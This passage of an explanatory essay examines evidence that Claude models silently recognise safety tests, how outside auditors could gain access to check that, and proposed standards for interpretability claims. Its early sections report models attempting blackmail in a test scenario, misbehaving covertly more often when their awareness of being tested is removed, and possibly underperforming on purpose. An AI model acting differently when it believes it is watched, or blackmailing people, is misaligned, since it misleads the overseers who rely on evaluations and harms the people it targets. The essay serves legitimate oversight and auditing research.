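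What the grader should count as awareness is also debatable. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to GPQA, a well-known set of difficult science questions. But recognising where a question comes from is different from believing that someone is testing you now. A student practising at home, for example, can recognise an old exam question.

The team can't observe what the model believes, so they changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the readings changed as expected. In one experiment, they built a steering vector by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding the vector raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. In another, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A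 multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld, who are otherwise critical of NLAs, acknowledge this corroboration. It rules out readings unrelated to testing, but the same results would appear if the NLA were describing the topic or style of the text. A rewritten exam question looks less like an exam question to any reader, and a vector made from a prompt about testing may simply add the topic of testing. The verbalizer might also infer that a text comes from a benchmark. The team speculates that it is less able to do so because it receives one activation instead of the whole transcript.

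The blackmail scenario provides the best available check on the NLA's readings, because there the model often wrote down its suspicion. The NLA flagged fewer of these transcripts than the grader that looked for stated recognition, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But the descriptions showed no awareness even at tokens right beside the model's statement. The method therefore missed recognition in the one place where outsiders could have confirmed it from the text. The team concludes that the readings can be used to compare evaluations but not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

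### Removing the recognition

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a version of the blackmail scenario, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers chose 28 such words and word fragments, removed their directions from the model's middle layers, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

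| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| States that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This is good evidence that recognising the test helps restrain Sonnet 4.5, though in most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. It is weaker evidence of silent recognition, since the unaltered model usually stated its suspicion. The removed words also included "experiment", "hypoth" and "fals", and a model that has trouble representing these ideas may become more gullible in general. Removing 28 unrelated words of similar importance would help show whether the effect is specific to recognising tests.

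Anthropic has run similar interventions before releasing models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the writer Mowshowitz, quotes the results from that model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Suppressing representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. The system card offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest, or it may use the thought "this could be a test" to spot misuse, which it would also do with real users. Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to test which is right.

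Anthropic used probes and an activation verbalizer on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reported unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken recognition. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites these figures as a reason to give outsiders more access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote it with AVERI, a non-profit that promotes the auditing of AI companies.

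Apollo's own evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Deleting passages about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results support the claim that recognising a test changes behaviour, using another developer's model and a method that doesn't touch activations. They don't show whether Claude recognises tests without saying so.

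### What agreement inside one laboratory proves

NLAs, the Jacobian lens and probes have different weaknesses, so if they all indicate recognition, a flaw specific to one method is unlikely to explain the result.

Methods that share a flaw are more likely to be wrong together. Suppose each of three methods wrongly reports recognition 10% of the time (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together 0.1% of the time. If half of each method's errors come from a shared cause, such as responding to text that is merely about tests, all three are wrong together at least 5% of the time, which is at least fifty times as often. Adding a fourth method with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

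The published results also come from different models. The NLA readings are for Opus 4.6, the experiment with removed words is on Sonnet 4.5 and the 6.5% figure is for Mythos Preview. Together they suggest that several Claude models represent something about tests, but they don't measure the same quantity. One company decided which transcripts to examine, what to count as awareness and which results to publish. This can cause problems even without bad faith. In the auditing game, Marks and colleagues found a simpler explanation for Team 1's autoencoder result only after they tried semantic search.

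Outsiders can repeat the methods on open models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small Jacobian lens example. This can expose faults in a method, but it can't establish what Opus 4.6 recognised.

### What outsiders received

An outsider who can only send prompts can still ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. The UK AI Security Institute did this with Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Both models could tell evaluations from real use when asked, though Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. This independently confirms that Claude models can recognise tests, but not that they do so silently when nobody asks, because the question itself may prompt the model to put the clues together.

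Apollo, an outside group, tested early versions of Opus 4.6 and confirmed that the model often said that it was being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no serious misalignment, but these statements were so frequent that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

The non-profit METR has had more access than most outsiders. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report. METR judged the argument, assessed the redactions in the public version, and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on unpublished evidence. A review like this can find gaps in a developer's reasoning, but it doesn't repeat the measurements.

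METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a wider exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, along with the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Raw reasoning is valuable because users often see only a summary. However, it can't reveal what a model recognizes but never writes down.

In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office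 space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

If Anthropic's risk assessors can read activations, METR's team presumably can too, and it would be the first outside group able to check the claim about silent recognition. The ban on sharing architecture details could hinder that check, because an auditor repeating an analysis of a layer has to know where the layer is and what feeds into it.

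OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert oversight and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the list of what Apollo will receive for the first stage. It includes selected models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and computing power for independent tests, but does not mention activations. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run through checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations.

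Only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the explicit task of analysing model internals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though the company will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Helping a developer debug its models may well make them safer, but it is different from checking the developer's public claims.

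Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

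### Why developers hesitate

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which Casper and colleagues wrote with Apollo Research's help, introduces the standard argument for deeper access. They argue that testing inputs and outputs can reveal a failure but gives little insight into its cause, and can easily miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. An auditor with the weights, activations and gradients can search for such inputs far more efficiently, examine the mechanism behind a failure and retrain the model to uncover hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

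The argument for access to a model's internals is stronger when the model may recognise a test without saying so, because no black-box test can settle whether it has. Apollo and AVERI therefore ask developers to provide intermediate activations by default when there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. They also ask for steerable endpoints, which are versions of the model that let an outside evaluator suppress recognition as the developer does. In general, they ask that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluation relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

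Developers worry about leaks. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. It also reported that the disputed information is often relevant to a model's risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. Supervising visitors also takes staff time that could be spent on safety work.

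These concerns are reasonable, but they are mostly about information leaving the company, and an evaluator working on company hardware can read activations without copying them elsewhere. Ensuring that evaluators are independent is harder. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already has a joint business group with the company. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business.

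Access to activations wouldn't guarantee an answer either, as the false alarms from deception probes showed in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

### Checking without handing over the weights

An auditor can run an experiment on a model without having a copy of it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service at Northeastern University with $9 million in funding from the US National Science Foundation, already makes this possible for open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes a short program that names the activations to read or change. The service runs the program alongside the model and returns only the requested values. The largest model it has hosted, Llama 3.1 405B, is too big for most university laboratories to run.

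A developer could offer the same service for a closed model and limit the results it returns. To check the readings for Opus 4.6, an auditor could submit new transcripts and a grading program, and receive only the share of transcripts flagged. A few percentages reveal very little about the weights. But the auditor would have to trust the developer to run the right program on the right model.

Secure enclaves reduce the need for trust. An enclave is a part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. It also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, containing a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If the fingerprint covers the weights and the auditor's program, the auditor can confirm that both ran unaltered. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on Nvidia's H100 processors and found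 that enclave protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7%.

Enclaves are vulnerable to someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, *TEE.fail* extracted secret keys from current enclaves using a device that cost under $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. The keys could be used to forge attestations. Enclaves usually protect a customer from a cloud company that has little reason to attack its own hardware. In an audit, the company under examination may own the machine and have a reason to tamper with it, so the auditor would want the machine in a building that neither side controls alone.

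Cryptographic proofs don't depend on trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment C, a short code computed from the weights W that fixes them without revealing them. For an input x, the developer then publishes a result h and a proof of this statement:

there are weights W that match C, and running the model with W on x gives h

Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about W. If h is an activation, the prover can extend the statement to a probe's reading d·h and keep the activation secret as well.

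The obstacle is computing time. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, proved a complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, though the run itself takes a fraction of a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving probe readings for 800 short transcripts (50 for each of 16 evaluations) would take about 200 hours. NLA readings need 50 descriptions per transcript, so proving them would take about 10,000 hours, even if the verbalizer were the same size as the model and each of the 40,000 descriptions needed only one proof. Frontier models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters.

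Spot checks would make this more practical. The developer commits to all the results in advance, and the auditor then picks some at random and demands proofs. If the developer had falsified 10% of the results, 30 random checks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching at least one. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those checks would take seven and a half hours.

A proof covers the weights the developer committed to, which may not be the weights that serve customers. An auditor could address this by also demanding proofs for a random sample of answers that real users received. Like an enclave, a proof establishes only that the developer computed the reading correctly. If an NLA responds to exam-like text instead of a belief about being tested, its readings can be misleading even when the developer proves they were computed correctly.

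### Rules and pledges in late 2026

Embedding evaluators is voluntary. So is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged in September to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

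AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which can be used to compare such arrangements. They range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification designed to withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. The levels are recommendations and have no legal force. A claim about silent recognition would need one of the higher levels, because an auditor at the lowest level must accept much of the company's information without checking it.

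Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover activations, but the article doesn't oblige developers to produce evidence about a model's internals on their own initiative.

The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to mentioning what this claim needs. It requires rigorous evaluations of the most capable models and measures to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Apollo and AVERI point out that the access it describes for a developer's in-house evaluators includes activations and gradients, "as appropriate". They want the EU to issue guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access for outside evaluators too.

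Apollo and AVERI also warn that models' silent recognition of tests could undermine the aims of California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the developers of the most capable models. Neither law requires evidence about a model's internal representations, nor does the White House accord. A developer can therefore comply with all three by reporting how a model behaved in tests, even if its own researchers suspect that the model had recognized the tests.

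## Proposed standards for stating and checking claims

There is no adopted standard for claims about what a neural network represents. In a paper presented at a leading language technology conference in July 2026, Lan and colleagues found no approach that researchers widely accept and consistently enforce. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Lan and colleagues use "replication" for repeating exactly the same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under varied conditions, reversing the definitions used so far.

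Researchers have made several proposals since 2024. They differ mainly in where they expect claims to go wrong.

### Recording the checks

Lan and colleagues think a lot of useful checking already happens but gets lost. For example, a comment under a blog post describes how one researcher retested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 with another method and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference.

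They propose a public platform where researchers could post such results at any time, including failed replications and unfinished work. Recurring lessons would become guidelines, which anyone could challenge with evidence. The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that rely on it as doubtful and alert people following those claims. It could have flagged every finding that relied on matching features between the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which shared a random seed.

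The proposal has precedents in other fields. MIAME, published in 2001, lists the minimum information that biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. GRADE is a framework for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Lan and colleagues have drafted examples of both reporting standards and frameworks for rating evidence.

Their example of a reporting guideline is a ten-step audit for activation patching. Auditors define the behaviour, collect the model version, code, prompts and seeds, check the corrupted prompts and the metric, reproduce some of the results, and then vary the study's methodological choices. In an imagined case, a hospital uses a model to spot heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The auditors reproduce the study's main plots with new seeds, but the study measured only the probability of the label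 "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one, so the study's central claim fails even though its main plots were reproduced.

One proposed program for rating claims would combine evidence about a circuit using weighted logical rules. It would score how close the circuit is to having no unnecessary parts, then convert the score into a grade from A to E. The proposal reports no grades for real studies.

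They did build a simple checklist tool, in which a language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and looks for ten things. A toy explanation of the indirect object circuit passed eight:

- a claim that the circuit is minimal
- evidence that it is sufficient for the behaviour
- evidence that it is necessary
- a small circuit
- tests on new data
- examples that are not cherry-picked
- interventions
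- null baselines

It failed the checks for repeating the analysis with several seeds and for exploring ties, where the search could have removed either of two equally unimportant components. The tool checks only the text, so a paper with a badly run null baseline could still pass.

Systematic replication has barely begun. Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research. ARBOR, a project from David Bau's laboratory, lets researchers post questions about reasoning models, find collaborators and share partial results, so it supports new research more than checks of old findings. Lan and colleagues report no results from either project, and their own platform has no users yet. They also point out that checking part of someone else's paper brings little prestige. Most of the replications described so far came from teams pursuing a new result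 of their own.

### Matching the words to the evidence

Lee and colleagues set three conditions for a claim about a model's internals. It must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, which for them means that the method finds the same mechanism across runs and despite small changes. And it must be predictive, so that it implies what will happen on inputs nobody has tried. They judge four families of methods by these conditions:

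| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and bases its answer on them. The "attention" row covers methods that explain an output by showing which tokens the model attended to. The "yes" for probing seems generous, given how sensitive probes are to choices made in the analysis.

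Prediction is the most useful of the three conditions for choosing between rival labels. In a hypothetical dataset of male doctors, the labels "doctor" and "male" are both reproducible, but they lead to different predictions for a text about a female doctor. An auditor should therefore ask for predictions about cases where the rival labels imply different results.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) focus on the gap between what researchers measured and what they wrote. They want researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity they are trying to measure), the kinds of intervention it involves, and the equivalence class (all the explanations the evidence can't distinguish).

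They sort claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a direction d that supposedly represents French, the rungs would be:

1. Association: d·x is higher on French text.
2. Intervention: removing d makes the model worse at predicting French text on average.
3. Counterfactual: in this particular sentence, the model would have predicted a different word if d had been absent.

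Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The counterfactual rung is hard to apply to neural networks, even though an auditor can rerun the same sentence with d removed, while a doctor can't rerun a patient's illness without the treatment. Joshi and colleagues argue that the rerun isn't enough without a causal model that specifies what stays fixed, but they leave open when patching would give the same answer as that model.

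They also tried to measure how often authors claim too much. Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the evidence supported. This does not mean the findings were wrong. The method also ignored hedges, so it treated "may encode" the same as "encodes".

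When seven language models classified the same claims with identical instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The share from Claude Opus 4.5 itself was 42% in this test. The 53.5% therefore depends heavily on the grader and the procedure. The team also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, placing it on the counterfactual rung in its grading guide but treating "X encodes Y" as a claim of association in its checklist for authors. A standard for wording would first have to define such words.

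### Testing against alternatives

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis picked up brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. If someone runs 100 tests on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will look like discoveries.

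In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with a language model. They gave 300 film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, and a simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive. A statistical correction deals with some false findings of this kind, but it doesn't help when an effect is well above chance and no larger than in a random network, as with the good feature labels for random transformers.

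They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Authors would declare which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure mistakes. Each candidate explanation e then has an average error:

error(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a circuit, one question might be how the output changes when a certain head is removed. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, authors should report all of them. This could be awkward in practice, since the tiny XOR network had about 45,500 explanations. Asking fewer questions wouldn't help. If some explanations answer every question perfectly, dropping a question can only add to their number.

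*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists several null baselines. Besides giving the whole network random weights, a researcher can randomise one block, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version of the model. These tests can be cheap. If k of B null runs score at least as well as the real analysis, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null runs matches the real result, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. But a null baseline can rule out only the alternative it was built to test. For example, a direction that represents Romance languages would easily score higher than a random network even if it were wrongly labeled "French".

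*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* offers a way to test whether an explanation gets the intermediate steps right. The analyst divides the network into stages and writes a program with the same number of stages. The analyst also supplies one function that translates activations into the program's values and another that translates them back. There are four tests, each with its own error rate:

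- Prefix equivalence: run the program from the input up to some stage, and compare its values with the network's.
- Component equivalence: give one stage of the program the network's own earlier values, and compare the results.
- Prefix replaceability: replace the network's early stages with the program's, and check whether the output changes.
- Component replaceability: replace only one stage, and check the output.

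The prefix tests are needed because small errors in separate stages can add up.

The team applied these tests to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. The transformer uses 34 neurons to try different assignments of true and false to five variables. In the simpler of two explanations, each neuron fires if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The more detailed explanation uses decision trees, which can also describe assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits on the error rates at 95% confidence.

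| Explanation | Predicted neuron states are wrong | Output changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

An auditor who looked only at outputs would have preferred the explanation that describes the neurons less accurately.

The results of these tests also depend on the analyst's choices. For a network that does modular addition, the team counted intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later stages, and the explanation matched the network on every test input. When the team instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate for one stage was 100%. The tests use only a sample of inputs, so unlike a compact proof, they give no guarantee for other inputs. They also need a program for every stage of the network, which nobody has for a large language model.

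### What each proposal would have caught

The earlier cases give a rough idea of how useful each proposal would be.

| Proposal | Problem it should catch | Problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public review and dependency records (Lan and colleagues) | Findings that rely on Gemma Scope's shared seed | A flaw that nobody has looked for |
| Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims (Lee and colleagues) | A "refusal" feature that fails on web text | The coset account of group multiplication |
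| Stated estimand and equivalence class (Joshi and colleagues) | Calling one of several circuits "the" circuit | Probing Othello-GPT for black and white discs |
| Statistical estimates with null baselines (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*) | Good labels for features of a random network | A "French" label on a direction for Romance languages |
| Tests of each stage (*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*) | Right outputs from wrong intermediate steps | Errors in models too large to explain completely |

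The coset account is the most instructive failure. Its predictions were testable and came true, so it would probably have met all three of Lee and colleagues' conditions. Researchers found the problem only when they ran the same interventions on networks without cosets. If authors could add only one requirement to current practice, a null baseline for interventions would be a good choice.

The Othello case is harder to guard against. "A linear probe recovers black and white discs poorly" is a correctly worded claim about association, so it would pass a wording check and still mislead readers. No form can supply the idea of labelling discs as "mine" and "yours", but someone might suggest it in a public discussion.

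Several proposals call for authors to vary their analytic choices, but none sets a minimum level of agreement for a claim. Filability, Mahale's test of whether most specifications lead to the same statement, could provide one.

### Objections to standards

A checklist can create false confidence. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that passing one should be only one part of judging a study. The danger grows if a regulator or customer sees only the grade. Publishing the failed items and the underlying data with the grade would let readers see what the auditor had checked.

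Another worry is that early standards could lock a young field into its current methods. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can start small and change often, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last. Recent history partly supports them. A detailed guideline for labelling autoencoder features would have been little help with the paragraphs that natural language autoencoders began producing in 2026, but the need for a null baseline and a test against rival explanations carried over easily. General requirements seem safe to adopt now, whereas rules for particular methods should probably have an expiry date.

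The deepest objection is that usefulness may matter more than a complete explanation. Nanda and others argued in 2025 for "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers choose measurable tasks that advance a larger goal and judge methods by success on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task carries over to other settings only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on autoencoder features, which failed when the kind of data changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness also needs a null baseline. In the auditing game, for example, an autoencoder helped Team 1 win, but a plain text search could have found the same documents.

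The pragmatists are right about cases where someone can measure the outcome directly. An engineer who wants a model to stop switching languages can count how often it does so, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model silently recognises tests can't measure this directly and must rely on the evidence for the explanation. The statistical approach also has limits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses, and requiring a full record for every early idea would waste a lot of time.

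### A record for the French direction

The following hypothetical record is a version of the claim "this direction represents French" that another auditor could test. The layer and all the thresholds are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This model uses direction d when predicting French text, and d is specific to French |
| Model version | Gemma 2 2B, base model, with a fingerprint of the weights file |
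| Location | Residual stream after layer 12, at every token except the first |
| Vector | d, a list of 2,304 numbers scaled to length 1, in a public file |
| Data used to find d | 1,000 sentences in each of ten languages; d is the average activation on French minus the average on the other nine |
| Test data | 1,000 new passages for each kind of text named below, from each of two new sources |
| Specification | Set the amount of d to its English average or to zero, and measure the percentage rise in loss; report all four combinations of replacement value and source |
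| Null baseline | 20 directions found in the same way after shuffling the language labels |
| Rival hypotheses | d stands for Romance languages, accented letters or France as a topic |
| Predicted effect of intervention | Loss rises by at least 5% on French, with or without accents, and by less than 1% on Spanish, Italian and English text about France |
| Failure condition | Any prediction fails in any of the four combinations, or any null direction raises the loss on French as much as d does |
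| Not claimed | That nothing else in the model does the same job |

If m is the average of d·x on English text, the main intervention is

x′ = x − (d·x − m) d

This sets the amount of d in every activation to a value typical of English. The model's predictions on ordinary English text should therefore hardly change, whatever d represents, so a small effect there is not evidence that d is specific to French. Spanish is a better test, because if d represents Romance languages in general, activations on Spanish text will also contain a lot of it, and the intervention should make the model's predictions worse there too.

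The null baseline uses shuffled labels because the claim is about whether the network uses d. A network with random weights, the usual baseline for a probe, can't predict French, so damaging it would reveal little. The auditor should move activations as far along each shuffled-label direction as along d. Otherwise the intervention along d might do more damage only because it changed the activations more.

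For a closed model, the developer could publish everything except the weights and the vector, and run the test on passages that an auditor submits.

Suppose the loss rises by 6% on French and 4% on Spanish. The claim has failed, even though the model clearly uses d for something. This is realistic, since Deng and colleagues found that some of the strongest French features in Gemma 2 2B were also among the strongest for Spanish. The author might now want to claim that d is a direction for Romance languages. Because the Spanish results suggested this new claim, it would need a new record and a test on languages that nobody has yet examined, such as Romanian.
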